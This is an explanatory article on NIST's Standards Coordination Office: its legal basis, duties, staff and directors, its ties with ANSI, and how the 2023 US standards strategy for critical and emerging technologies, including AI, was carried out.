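# NIST's Standards Coordination Office: its directors and its part in AI standards

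## What does the Standards Coordination Office do, and where does it sit in the US standards system?

The Standards Coordination Office (SCO) is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory and a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce. It advises NIST's leadership on standards policy, helps other federal agencies use privately written standards, and leads NIST's dealings with foreign governments on standards. About 35 people worked there in mid-2026. Private organisations write most standards in the United States, so writing them is not among the office's listed duties.

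### How the United States makes standards

A standard in this sense is a document, which specialists often call a "documentary standard" to distinguish it from the physical and measurement standards that NIST also maintains. The government's working definition comes from Circular A-119, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which defines a standard as rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, meant for common and repeated use (OMB, 2016). The definition covers test methods, definitions of terms, labelling requirements and formats for exchanging data. It excludes professional rules of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so it presumably also excludes a company's published AI principles.

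Conformity assessment is the separate task of showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. A supplier can declare this itself, or an outside body can test, inspect or certify. Accreditors check that the laboratories and certifiers are competent.

Hundreds of private bodies write standards in the United States, including professional societies, industry associations, and organizations that exist only to write standards. In *Setting the Standards*, his March 2022 testimony to Congress, acting NIST head James Olthoff described the system as bottom-up and industry-driven, with the government as an "equal and interested partner", in contrast to the government-directed systems of a number of other countries. Thousands of federal employees, including nearly 570 of NIST's technical staff, sit on private committees but do not control the outcome.

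Although Olthoff was speaking for an agency whose job includes promoting this system, he acknowledged two possible weaknesses. Small and medium-sized firms may lack the money and staff to take part. Industry may also not organise itself in time in some fields of national importance, such as AI, and he wanted the government to act as a convener if that happened.

The government prefers private standards that qualify as "voluntary consensus standards." OMB requires these to come from an open process in which no single interest dominates, with published procedures, a way to appeal, and general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. The standards body's patent policy must also require owners of patents that the standard relies on to license them on reasonable or royalty-free terms.

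### The 1995 Act and Circular A-119

Congress wrote the preference for private standards into law in section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996. All federal agencies must use technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted. They must also consult those bodies, and join in their work when that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use something else if a private standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to OMB, which reports these explanations to Congress each year. The policy goes back to the 1980s. The Department of Energy describes it as turning the executive branch from a developer of internal standards into a customer of external ones.

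The circular, whose current version took effect in January 2016, defines "impractical" fairly permissively. The term covers a standard that would be infeasible, inadequate for the agency's needs, or merely less useful than another. The agency makes that judgment itself. In effect, the law creates a presumption in favour of private standards and requires agencies to explain exceptions.

The Act authorised NIST to coordinate conformity assessment activities, and under the circular, agencies send their explanations to OMB through NIST. Within NIST, SCO does this work and also trains and advises agencies. According to the Department of Commerce, the office trained 1,087 federal employees in fiscal year 2025, including 11 in its annual "Standards Boot Camp". Section 12(d) gives NIST no power to overrule an agency that prefers to write its own standard.

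The office also compiles the yearly count of exceptions. Karen Reczek's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Two of the 23 reporting agencies each adopted one new government-written standard in place of a private one. No agency withdrew any, which left 83 in use. That total excludes the Department of Defense and NASA, which report by category.

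The 83 government-written standards are very few compared with the more than 8,000 private standards that Olthoff counted in federal regulations in 2022, and Reczek takes the agencies' conduct as a sign that the law works. The number is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies fill in the forms themselves and need not list a government-written standard where no similar private one exists. The records are also inconsistent. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's form gives a current total of zero above a table with three entries. The abstract on NIST's catalogue page, Reczek (2026), lists four agencies adding six standards, while the report lists two agencies adding two.

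### The office's duties and staff

SCO sits under NIST's associate director for laboratory programs. The fullest public list of its duties is in NIST's 2024 job notice for a new SCO director. According to the notice, the director advises the associate director, that official's deputy and the head of NIST on standards policy, and looks for standards activities that NIST ought to join. The director also leads NIST's contacts on standards with foreign governments and coordinates with other agencies, private companies and standards bodies.

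Much of SCO's other work is operational, and a good deal of it concerns trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must notify one another of planned regulations that could act as trade barriers, and must keep an office that answers questions about them. NIST does this for the United States. Under the notice, SCO's director is responsible for monitoring federal and state regulations and notifying the WTO. NIST also passes other countries' notifications to American subscribers. In fiscal year 2021, by Olthoff's account, it sent them nearly 4,000 and processed over 250 of their comments on other countries' plans. The Office of the US Trade Representative, not NIST, coordinates the American position in any dispute.

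SCO's director is also the US designating authority for mutual recognition agreements, under which countries accept each other's test results, notably for telecommunications equipment. The director oversees both the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which accredits testing and calibration laboratories, and the quality management system for NIST's measurement services.

The office is organised according to this list. NIST's *Standards Coordination Office Staff* page of June 2026 shows Dana Leaman as director, with a deputy, a small headquarters and three working groups.

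| Part of the office | People listed |
|---|---|
| International Standards Policy and Coordination Group | 8 |
| National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program | 12 |
| Standards and Conformity Assessment Services Group | 9 |
| Headquarters, including the director and deputy | 6 |

Five of the office's 35 staff are contractors or associates. A third of the staff work on laboratory accreditation, more than work on international policy. No group is devoted to a particular technology, such as AI or quantum computing. The technical experts who sit on standards committees for those fields work mostly in NIST's laboratories.

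### The Interagency Committee on Standards Policy

SCO's main channel to the rest of the government is the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy (ICSP). Under its charter, the head of each member agency appoints a senior official to the committee, who also serves as the agency's "Standards Executive" and is responsible for its standards policy. The committee meets at least three times a year. NIST provides the secretariat, and NIST's director or a designee chairs the committee.

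The committee's members share information about the standards they use and the bodies they sit on, and they try to keep their policies consistent. A majority can set up a task group. A recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce about the circular needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, and the chair votes only to break a tie. The charter does not let the committee order an agency to adopt a standard or take a particular position in a standards body.

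According to the job notice, SCO's director chairs the committee "at the discretion of the NIST Director", but practice has varied. NIST's *ICSP Committee Chairs* page for fiscal year 2013 lists Mary Saunders, then SCO's director, as chair. By April 2025, NIST listed Reczek, the SCO employee who wrote the annual report, as chair and another SCO employee as vice chair.

Attendance may be a bigger constraint than voting rules. On the membership list that NIST last updated in April 2025, 14 of 35 agencies had no Standards Executive, and eight of those 14 had no representative at all. (The count leaves out OMB, which has a liaison.) The empty seats included those of the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation. Chartered working groups do more specialised work. In fiscal year 2025 there were four, covering advanced communications, semiconductors, conformity assessment and AI.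 The AI group now operates under NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*.

### ANSI and its memorandum with NIST

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit organisation, coordinates standards work in the private sector. It accredits standards bodies, which means it checks that their procedures are open and balanced enough. It also represents the United States in the two largest general standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

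Representation matters because countries, not companies, vote in ISO and IEC. An American firm or agency with a view on a draft takes it to the US advisory group for that subject, which works out the national position. The United States can lose votes in these bodies. The Department of Commerce reported that in June 2025 ISO approved a subcommittee on express courier services that China's standards administration had proposed and the United States had opposed. In January 2026 the United States formed an advisory group for the subcommittee, chaired by the department's International Trade Administration.

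A memorandum of understanding sets out how ANSI and NIST divide the work. ANSI mainly gains recognition. Quality Magazine's *NIST and ANSI Continue Partnership* (2003) reports that NIST used the 2003 version to reconfirm its recognition of ANSI as the US member of ISO and the sponsor of the US committee to the IEC. NIST gains a single counterpart in a system of several hundred bodies, and a partner in getting federal agencies to take part. ANSI (2019) described the purpose of that year's version as communication and coordination between the public and private sectors, and effective federal participation in standards-setting.

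The two sides extended the agreement in November 2024, with an end date of 4 May 2026 (ANSI, 2024). Six weeks after that date, *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards*, a presentation by NIST's Heather Evans and SCO's director (Evans and Leaman, 2026), still listed the memorandum as one of NIST's ways of strengthening public-private partnership. Presumably the parties had renewed it or were continuing as if they had.

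Beyond the memorandum, NIST is also a government member of ANSI. In 2011, when SCO was new, ANSI noted that Saunders sat on its board of directors and executive committee and chaired its National Policy Committee, while also chairing the government's interagency committee. In 2000 NIST announced a grant to help ANSI represent the country in ISO and IEC, which ANSI's president welcomed as support "without introducing government 'control'". In December 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left to join ANSI (NIST, 2025). ANSI, a private body, also publishes the United States Standards Strategy, the general statement of how the country develops standards. These close ties make coordination easy, but they also mean that the office advising the government on private standards has long had a seat inside the organisation that represents them.

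### A worked example: button batteries

A recent safety rule shows how this system works. Reese's Law, a federal statute, required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to set safety requirements for products containing button or coin batteries, and for the labels on the batteries' own packaging. The 1995 Act required the commission to look first for suitable private standards.

For the products, the commission found UL 4200A, a standard from the private body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) that covers both performance and labelling. The commission incorporated it by reference, which means that the regulation cites the document and compliance becomes mandatory. ANSI played an earlier part by accrediting the bodies whose standards the commission mostly works with, including UL and ASTM International. The commission's staff also take part in standards work, and in fiscal year 2024 they were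 involved in voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards.

SCO can advise an agency on which standards exist and how much testing to demand, and it notifies the WTO if a proposed rule might affect trade. The commission's Standards Executive can learn through ICSP whether another agency already cites the same standard or a different edition of it. An agency that is buying goods uses much the same process, except that the standard goes into the contract and binds only the supplier. In either case, a laboratory may have to test the product, and SCO's accreditation programme may accredit that laboratory.

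A private body often holds the copyright in its standard and sells copies, even after the text has become part of the law through incorporation by reference. OMB heard about this problem at length when it revised the circular. Some commenters wanted every such standard free online, while others replied that many bodies already offered read-only access. OMB left the legal test to the Office of the Federal Register and told agencies to weigh, among other things, the price of a copy and whether the people affected can afford it.

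The commission's staff assessed 14 private, international and Australian standards for the battery packaging and found that none met the statute's labelling requirements on its own. So the commission wrote its own labelling requirement, drawing on several of those standards, and explained why in its annual report to NIST. That requirement is one of the two new exceptions in Reczek's count for 2024.

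## Who has directed the office, and what did they bring to it?

Four people have directed SCO since 2011, when the office was new, and a fifth, Stephanie Hooker, may have done so briefly. The dates after 2014 are uncertain, and several come only from job titles in slides.

| Director | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Saunders | March 2011 | Late 2012 |
| George Arnold | Mid-March 2013 | 31 May 2014 |
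| Gordon Gillerman | Mid-2014 as acting director; permanent by November 2020 | Unclear, probably 2024 |
| Stephanie Hooker | "Incoming" in October 2024; unclear whether she took office | Unclear |
| Dana Leaman | Acting by June 2025; permanent by June 2026 | Still director in June 2026 |

### Mary Saunders and George Arnold

When NIST appointed Saunders in March 2011, she was deputy assistant secretary for manufacturing and services in the Commerce Department's trade agency, according to ANSI's *People on the Move*. Before she first joined NIST in 1993, she had spent four years running a Commerce Department team on the European single market, where she set up a programme to track European product safety standards and testing requirements. She had also headed NIST's Standards Services Division, which advised federal agencies.

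As director, Saunders chaired ICSP and tried to get agencies more involved in standards. In September 2011 she briefed ANSI members on a new White House subcommittee meant to engage agencies on standards policy and explain the American system abroad (ANSI, 2011). In February 2012 she told the House science committee that emerging technologies such as smart grids, nanotechnology, cloud computing and emergency communications made these "exciting times in the standards world" (Saunders, 2012).

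She left to become NIST's associate director for management resources, a job that ANSI's *People on the Move* (2012) compared to that of a chief operating officer. It is unclear who ran SCO for about the next three months.

Arnold, an engineer, had been a vice president at Bell Laboratories, president of the standards arm of IEEE (a large engineering society) and a vice president of the standards body ISO. He joined NIST in 2006 and became national coordinator for the smart grid, the effort to add digital communications to the electricity network. That work required common standards so that equipment from different makers could exchange data.

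On 20 February 2013, Arnold told colleagues in *Dr. George Arnold to Take on New Role as Director* that he would move to SCO in mid-March, subject to the Commerce Department's approval. He kept his seat on the board of the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel, through which NIST worked with industry, and hoped to apply the lessons of that programme to other "issues of critical national need". The smart grid is a good example of the government acting as a convener, the role Olthoff later described. Arnold had less than 15 months to repeat that approach at SCO before he retired on 31 May 2014 to return to the private sector. ANSI's *People on the Move* for that month named Gillerman as his acting successor.

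### Gordon Gillerman

Gillerman probably ran the office for about a decade, much longer than anyone else. The sources don't show when his appointment became permanent. His slides from November 2020 call him director, without "acting", but the change may have come much earlier. According to the speaker biographies in NIST's *Fundamentals of Standards and Conformity Assessment for Federal Agencies* (2022), Warren Merkel stopped running the laboratory accreditation programme in 2015 and by early 2022 held Gillerman's old job as chief of standards services. If Merkel went straight to that job, NIST had filled it by 2015, which it would have been less likely to do while Gillerman was only acting director and might return.

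He specialised in conformity assessment. He began as a staff engineer for medical devices and information technology at UL, the largest American organisation for product safety certification, and later led its government affairs work in Washington. At NIST he helped to improve the performance standards and certification programme for police body armour, for which the Commerce Department gave him a gold medal in 2010. The department gave him a silver medal in 2013 for helping American certifiers gain access to China's compulsory certification system. That work also served trade, because foreign testing rules can keep a product out of a market even when its design is sound.

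He made a similar point to companies. In a 2016 IEEE online course, which Standards University excerpts, he described cases in which firms would have benefited from considering conformity assessment earlier, while still designing the product. A company that learns about a required test late may have to redesign the product or delay its sale.

His later talks were more about the government's role and competition with China. Gillerman (2020), in *Maintaining U.S. Leadership in International Standards Bodies*, told a roundtable of government, university and industry representatives that standards affect 93% of global trade, a figure from a 2016 Commerce Department report. The figure presumably measures how much trade is subject to standards, not how much standards increase or reduce it. He said the private sector's leading role in American standards reflects American culture.

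He also explained why high-technology standards can be worth a lot of money to the companies that help write them. A participant may offer its patented technology for inclusion in a standard. If nobody can meet the standard without that technology, the patent becomes "standards-essential", and every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence. Established standards bodies therefore generally set licensing terms and require participants to disclose such patents.

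Gillerman gave his fullest public statement on emerging technology in June 2021, in a talk to NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In the talk, *Critical and Emerging Technology Standards Development* (Gillerman, 2021), he argued that standards "define future markets", that China's participation was growing, and that NIST was "stepping up" its coordination and leadership in response. He compared countries' leadership in three organisations: IEEE; 3GPP, which writes mobile network specifications; and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a treaty organisation.

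| Organisation | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE committees | 68% | 8% |
| 3GPP specification groups | 23% | 27% |
| ITU questions under study | 5% | 40% |

In these numbers, the American position varies greatly between organisations, which is a reason to target federal effort. The American share is very high at IEEE, which has its headquarters in the United States, and very low at ITU, where governments are the members. The numbers do not support a general claim that China dominates international standards. The data are from April and May 2019, cover only selected groups within each organisation, and give each country's share among the top nine countries, not among all participants. Leading a group is also not the same as getting a proposal adopted. According to NIST's *Minutes of the June 8th, 2021 Webinar Meeting* (2021), Gillerman said that China's lead at ITU might change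 because the US government was reorganising to engage better.

He contrasted the American system with a Chinese one that the central government organises. But in his slides he listed more standards development by the Chinese private sector among the aims of China Standards 2035, a strategy project that China's standards administration launched in 2018.

In response to Chinese competition, Gillerman wanted NIST's own experts to take a larger and more influential part in standards work, and federal employees to become better at it. He also wanted the Commerce and State Departments to supply "timely, clear and actionable information" on foreign threats and opportunities, and to work with like-minded countries to support industry-led standards. In future, NIST might also pass critical information to American companies and help American experts gain influence. He did not propose that the government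 write more standards, and private experts would still do most of the drafting.

That may not be enough against a government that directs its country's effort centrally. SCO's resources were modest. Its coordination budget rose by $750,000 that year, and over 6,000 people had by then attended its standards training. Gillerman also listed a draft national standards strategy for critical and emerging technology, two years before the White House published the final version.

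He said little about AI. The 2021 slides show that ICSP already had an AI working group, and the minutes record that he named AI and biotechnology as areas where NIST was increasing its role. Neither talk covered what AI standards should contain or how to test whether an AI system meets one, though conformity assessment was his field.

He also advised the US Trade Representative on technical barriers to trade, according to NIST's *2022 ANSI Astin-Polk International Standards Medal* (2022). He led American cooperation on standards for critical and emerging technologies in the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and in the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). The notice gives no results, so it is difficult to judge what these talks achieved.

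### The vacancy and Dana Leaman

Gillerman was still at NIST on 14 February 2024, when he attended another meeting of the advisory committee (NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting*, 2024). NIST then advertised the director's job, with applications due by 3 June. He probably left the post that year, but no source establishes the date.

On 29 October 2024, *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (Morrow and Hooker, 2024) listed Hooker as "Incoming Director (pending)". She is a materials scientist who, according to NIST's *Stephanie Hooker, Ph.D*, once led the agency's Materials Reliability Division in Colorado. The Commerce Department had to approve Arnold's appointment, so "pending" may have meant that it had yet to approve hers. In February 2025, NIST (2025) listed her among its staff at the advisory committee's meeting,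 not on its leadership board. This is weak evidence that she was not yet director, because NIST had listed Gillerman the same way in 2021, when he was certainly director.

By 10 June 2025, Leaman was SCO's acting director, according to a list of leadership changes in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025). Craig Burkhardt was acting head of NIST at the time. It is unclear who ran the office between Gillerman's departure and Leaman's appointment, or whether Hooker ever took up the post.

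Leaman built her career in laboratory accreditation, the work of SCO's largest group. According to MSC's *Dana Leaman*, a conference biography, she joined the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, a private accreditor, in 2000 and moved to NIST's accreditation programme in 2008. There she managed the accreditation of laboratories that test cryptography, information security and voting systems, and in 2016 she became the programme's chief. She has a chemistry degree and has chaired a committee of ILAC, the international association of accreditors. This experience is useful for a field such as AI, where someone will eventually have to decide which testers are competent, although the biography does not mention AI.

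As director, Leaman has mostly presented programmes that help Americans take part in standards work. In June 2025, while still acting director, Leaman (2025) briefed the advisory committee on NIST's new Standardization Center of Excellence. A year later, Evans and Leaman described a programme that funds NIST staff proposals on international standards for emerging technologies. It can pay for measurement research before a standard exists, setting up a new American advisory group, or helping people apply a finished standard. The money comes from an increase that Congress gave NIST in fiscal year 2023, so the programme's funding predates her tenure.

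Evans and Leaman also described an information service that sends a newsletter on international standards every two weeks to more than 1,500 federal employees. It plans to launch a database and overhaul the government's standards website in 2026 and 2027. Gillerman had asked for something similar in 2021. To the earlier concern about Chinese influence, Evans and Leaman added the concern that EU regulation would produce European standards that disadvantage American companies. Four years earlier, Gillerman had been leading standards cooperation with the EU.

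The latest dated evidence that Leaman is director is from June 2026, when she gave that presentation and NIST listed her at the head of the office's staff. She probably still held the post in December 2026, but no source dated after June confirms it.

### Movement between NIST and ANSI

Saunders, Arnold and Gillerman all had close ties to ANSI. Arnold chaired its board from 2003 to 2005, before he joined NIST. Saunders sat on the board while she directed SCO, and was a vice chair of it in her later NIST job. On 1 March 2017 she moved to ANSI as vice president for government relations and public policy (ANSI, 2017). According to the Atlantic Council, her work there includes advocating that federal agencies use private standards more and send more staff to help write them. She had pursued much the same goal while working in government.

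ANSI and NIST have also honoured each other's staff. ANSI gave awards to all three directors, and Gillerman received its conformity assessment medal in 2012 and its international standards medal in 2022. In October 2020, when Saunders had been at ANSI for over three years, NIST added her to its portrait gallery of distinguished staff (ANSI, 2020).

Laurie Locascio made the most senior move, from director of NIST to president and chief executive of ANSI. She had been a researcher, laboratory head and acting associate director for laboratory programs at NIST, the last being the post to which SCO reports, before she became director in April 2022. ANSI's board elected her on 7 October 2024, and ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024) announced the election the next day. NIST gave 1 January 2025 as her starting date.

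The 2024 job notice called for extensive knowledge of standards policy and leadership experience in an organisation whose mission involves standards, and not many people have both. Someone who has worked in both government and private standards organisations knows how ANSI forms a national position for ISO and which federal experts could contribute to it, which probably makes it easier to involve agencies before a vote.

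Moves between SCO and ANSI could weaken SCO's independence as an adviser. An agency considering a private standard should hear about its drawbacks, such as the price of copies or the absence of small firms from the committee. ANSI's members include the organisations that write standards, many of which sell them. An official who has served on ANSI's board, or who might like to work there, could be slower to raise such drawbacks. There appears to be no published criticism of these moves, and no evidence that any director slanted their advice. Congress has also told agencies to prefer private standards, so a director who favours them is mostly carrying out the law.

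The concern is stronger where NIST has discretion, especially in its own dealings with ANSI. NIST and ANSI extended their memorandum of understanding in November 2024, after NIST's director had accepted ANSI's top job. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters that affect a future employer's finances, so someone else may well have handled the extension. NIST could remove the doubt in such cases by publishing who recused themselves and who made the decision.

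Leaman's known ties are more to accreditation and measurement organisations than to ANSI. The NIST accreditation programme she used to run overlaps with ANSI's National Accreditation Board, since both accredit testing and calibration laboratories.

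## What did the 2023 national standards strategy promise, and what came of it?

In its 2023 strategy on standards for important new technologies, the federal government promised more research money, more American participants, better training and closer work with allies. It set few deadlines and named few responsible agencies, so most of these promises are hard to check. The clearest result is a centre run by a private standards body. The centre was still operating in mid-2026, but by then NIST had largely stopped mentioning the strategy.

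### Objectives and technologies

The Biden administration announced the *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* on 4 May 2023. "Critical and emerging" technologies are advanced ones that matter for American competitiveness and national security. The strategy lists eight fields: communications, semiconductors, AI, biotechnology, positioning and timing services, digital identity and distributed ledgers, clean energy, and quantum technology. It also lists six applications, including carbon capture, cybersecurity and biobanking (storing biological samples).

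The strategy's list of fields has one entry on AI, which says that developers must make AI trustworthy and manage its risks. None of the strategy's eight "lines of effort" contains an action specific to AI, though the strategy does promise to get more Americans into early standards work on quantum technology. Detailed policy on AI standards came in a separate plan in 2024.

| Objective | Lines of effort |
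|---|---|
| Investment | 1. More research funding; 2. Standards that address risk, security and resilience |
| Participation | 3. Fewer barriers for private participants; 4. Better communication between government and the private sector; 5. More influence for the United States and like-minded countries |
| Workforce | 6. Education and training in standards |
| Integrity and inclusivity | 7. Closer cooperation with allies; 8. Broader representation, including from emerging economies |

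The White House promised more money for pre-standardization work, meaning the research, measurement and drafting that come before a standards body begins a formal standard. The argument was that standards come from technical contributions, which come from research, so a country that pays for measurement and testing early has more to offer when drafting begins. The White House pointed to the president's 2024 budget request, which had $210 billion for research and development, nearly $9 billion more than the year before. But Congress decides what agencies receive. According to budget slides from NIST (2026), the agency's laboratory funding was $857.2 million in both 2024 and 2025, and fell to $843.9 million in 2026.

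Participation may be even harder for the government to change. The White House gave four reasons why American companies stay away from standards committees. The technology may be too immature, the company may want to protect its intellectual property, it may have more urgent uses for its money, or it may not know about the work. Information and financial help could bring in companies with the last two problems, but are unlikely to persuade one that is guarding a trade secret.

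A few of the strategy's commitments were specific enough to check. The National Science Foundation was to change its grant rules to cover standards work, and the government was to support a Standards Center of Excellence led by non-federal organisations; both did so. Some of the strategy's other examples were already complete in 2023, such as a 2022 change to export controls that let companies release certain technology in standards work.

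The strategy has no named authors, and no source shows who wrote the text. ANSI (2023) credited the administration, the National Security Council and NIST with developing it, and NIST's director, Locascio, presented it at a White House summit. NIST said in a fact sheet that it was leading implementation across the government, and gave SCO as the contact. SCO's director had listed a draft in 2021. SCO probably did much of the staff work.

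### The dispute over China

The fourth objective was largely a response to China. The White House accused China of trying to undermine the integrity of standards development. It wrote that China "is seen as" using investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals, and steering work towards the bodies where it has most influence. It also accused China of promoting standards through proxy companies, regardless of technical merit, to entrench its position in some markets, but it gave no example of any of these practices.

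Congress was already worried about China's influence on international technology standards, and its defence authorisation act for 2021 required a study of the subject, which NIST paid for. In March 2022, Olthoff told a House Science subcommittee that NIST had received 40 responses to its request for public comment and that a contractor would deliver the report by January 2023. He was less alarmed than the White House would be a year later. He said that NIST welcomed wider participation, and that China was investing in standards because setting them has commercial value, which attracts other countries too.

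The right policy depends partly on whether China is competing within the rules or breaking them. If it is competing, the obvious response is to send more and better American experts. If it is breaking the rules through coercion, the response would be diplomacy and perhaps more direct government involvement. But the U.S. government would have a weaker case against China directing its companies' standards work if it did the same with its own.

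American industry wanted money and experts from the federal government, but not direction. In ANSI's *U.S. Government Releases Implementation Roadmap for National Standards Strategy* (2024), Saunders, by then an ANSI executive, supported "strong and sustained funding" for research and welcomed government experts "as stakeholders". The administration mostly agreed. An official quoted in Nextgov's *First National Standards Strategy Aims to Keep U.S. Competitive in Emerging Tech* (2023) said the effort would "not displace the private sector or dictate to them". In 2024 the White House said its talks with allies were not meant to encourage countries to vote as a bloc.

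The evidence for the fear is mixed. The White House reported that Americans held 10% fewer leadership positions in ISO in 2021 than in 2016, but that decline could have many causes. It also thought the trend was beginning to reverse because an American had won the election for head of the ITU, though one election at a different organisation is very weak evidence of a reversal.

Fu (付, 2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* ("China leads development of 29 foundational international AI standards"), reported on a briefing by China's market regulator on 24 November 2026. Sun Wei, a deputy department head there, said China was leading work on 29 foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC, on subjects such as data governance, human–machine interaction and safety. The regulator was also working through 15 technical organisations to coordinate 49 standards for uses of AI in particular industries. Fu described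 this as a shift from active participation to leadership.

The announcement supports the claim that the Chinese state organises the country's standards work, but it doesn't show how much influence China has. The figures count projects in development, some of which may fail or change greatly before other countries approve them, and there is no total to compare them with. Nothing in the announcement points to coercion. One of the industry standards, on running smart cities, involves experts from 16 countries.

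Adoption would be better evidence of influence. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said at the briefing that EU institutions had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as an important reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules. If so, a Chinese-led standard is affecting regulation in a large market. But Fan's institute has an interest in the claim, and the report doesn't name the EU institutions.

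### The 2024 roadmap

NIST started planning how to carry out the strategy in September 2023, when it asked for public comments in its *Request for Information on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards* (2023). It later extended the deadline to 22 December. It then published a draft roadmap and accepted comments on it until 12 July 2024 (NIST 2024). The final version, the White House's *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), came out on 26 July, which left only two weeks to consider comments on a plan for the whole government.

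The roadmap has 16 immediate actions and 35 numbered long-term ones, none with a completion date. Six of the immediate actions are to track existing programmes, agreements, experts or issues, and others are for agencies to "identify opportunities". Only two of the 35 long-term actions put a named federal body in charge. The table shows the clearest assignments.

| Task | Responsible | Timing |
|---|---|---|
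| Create a process for updating the list of technologies | National Science and Technology Council, a White House body | Update the list every two years |
| Survey standards work in each technology, with ANSI and others | ICSP | None |
| Keep a database of federal participation in standards committees | Each agency, for its own entries | Yearly reports; agencies update entries "biannually" |
| Propose funding for the long-term actions | Each agency | None |

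The roadmap is closer to a list of suggestions than a work plan. Agencies had to pay for the immediate actions from their existing budgets. To fund the rest, they had to persuade the administration and then Congress. ICSP was a natural choice for the surveys, but it cannot compel an agency to contribute.

The White House attributed only one programme to SCO by name, the Strategic Standards Information Service, which was to collect data on emerging standards and help federal staff influence them. The service's database was still in planning when Evans and Leaman spoke in June 2026, and it is unclear whether it will include the participation records in the roadmap.

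Other agencies did take some concrete steps. The White House fact sheet *Implementing the National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2024) reported that the National Science Foundation's grant guide now explicitly encouraged researchers to take part in standards development, which the foundation treats as an example of the "broader impacts" of the research it funds. In June 2024 the US patent office signed an agreement with its British counterpart on licensing standards-essential patents. The State Department had started a project to help other countries adopt international standards and to persuade more of them to share the American view of how to make standards. Much of the rest of the fact sheet describes work that agencies were already doing, such as the Defense Department's cooperation with NATO.

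### ANSI's strategy

The White House meant ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy*, not the government's own strategy, to be the main statement of American standards policy. ANSI's strategy dates from 2000 and is updated every five years. ANSI's board approved the latest edition on 10 December 2025, and ANSI published it the following month. Saunders is the staff contact for it.

The new edition has four objectives: to strengthen the American commitment to international standards, demonstrate the value of standards, make their development more efficient, and address "opportunities and challenges head-on". These overlap substantially with the 2023 strategy, especially on training, emerging technologies and pre-standardization work. The biggest difference is that the White House was instructing federal agencies, while ANSI is trying to coordinate companies, standards bodies, consumer groups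 and government, and cannot give orders to any of them.

ANSI's strategy also covers every industry. Some commenters in 2025 asked ANSI to choose technologies for early action, but it declined because priorities change, according to its *U.S. Standards Strategy 2025 Summary of Comments Received* (2025). Others asked for a clearer account of the government's role. ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy (Draft)* (October 2025) describes that role as "complementary", which means representing public interests and making sure that smaller companies have a voice. The draft warns about attempts to exploit standards for geopolitical gain but never mentions China. ANSI has good reason to be tactful, because it has to work with China's representatives in ISO.

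ANSI called monitoring progress the most important suggestion it received for carrying out the strategy. In March 2026 it said it would track data such as the number of Americans in international leadership positions and report on the data that year (ANSI, 2026). That would be more than the government has published about its own strategy, although counting positions has the same weakness as counting Chinese projects.

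### The Standardization Center of Excellence

The Standardization Center of Excellence is the best test of what the 2023 strategy achieved, because the centre had a budget, an operator and a list of tasks. NIST chose ASTM International, a private standards body, to run it. In its October 2024 announcement, NIST said the centre's work would align with the 2023 strategy and the roadmap.

Under the terms described by Leaman (2025) in *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, ASTM can receive up to $6 million for the first two years and up to $3 million a year for the next three, for a maximum of $15 million. The money depends on congressional funding and a satisfactory review each year, and NIST may extend the award afterwards. Even the maximum averages only $3 million a year, less than 0.4% of NIST's laboratory budget for 2026.

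The centre has four lines of effort:

- **Pre-standardization engagement:** bringing experts together to write early documents that a standards body can later develop.
- **Workforce capacity building:** workshops, simulations and "boot camps", including some for executives.
- **An information and data sharing hub:** a central source on standards activities and how to join them.
- **Collaborative pilot programmes:** joint work between NIST and industry to prepare selected technologies for standards.

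ASTM planned to pass some of the money to two other organisations, according to the award record on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts and grants. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers would help with frameworks, conferences and education, and the company Accuris would help lead the centre and train people.

The centre opened in January 2025 under the name Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies (ASCET). Nearly 200 people came to its first workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, on 14–15 May 2025, where they discussed gaps in standards and barriers to taking part. ASTM International (2025) published the workshop report in September.

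By June 2026 the centre had published surveys of standards work in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and a first version of the information hub, according to Evans and Leaman. It was still developing introductory training modules, a tool for judging whether a technology is ready for standards, an analysis of gaps in resources, and a second version of the hub. Evans and Leaman listed no completed pilot programme. This is modest output for about 18 months, and most of it is information about standards. The surveys could help a small company decide which committee to join, but there are no published figures on whether anyone has joined one because of the centre.

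It is also unclear how much the centre has spent. The initial two-year period should have ended in late 2026 or early 2027, and no public source shows whether NIST has approved the next payment. One reason to expect approval is that when Congress cut the laboratory budget for 2026, NIST said it would protect its work on measurements and standards for critical and emerging technologies.

### The strategy since January 2025

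The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the 2023 strategy or replaced it with another government-wide standards strategy. The White House copies are now in an archive of the Biden administration's website, as is routine when a president leaves office. NIST still has its fact sheet online, with a notice that the page is no longer updated, but that doesn't show that the strategy is in force.

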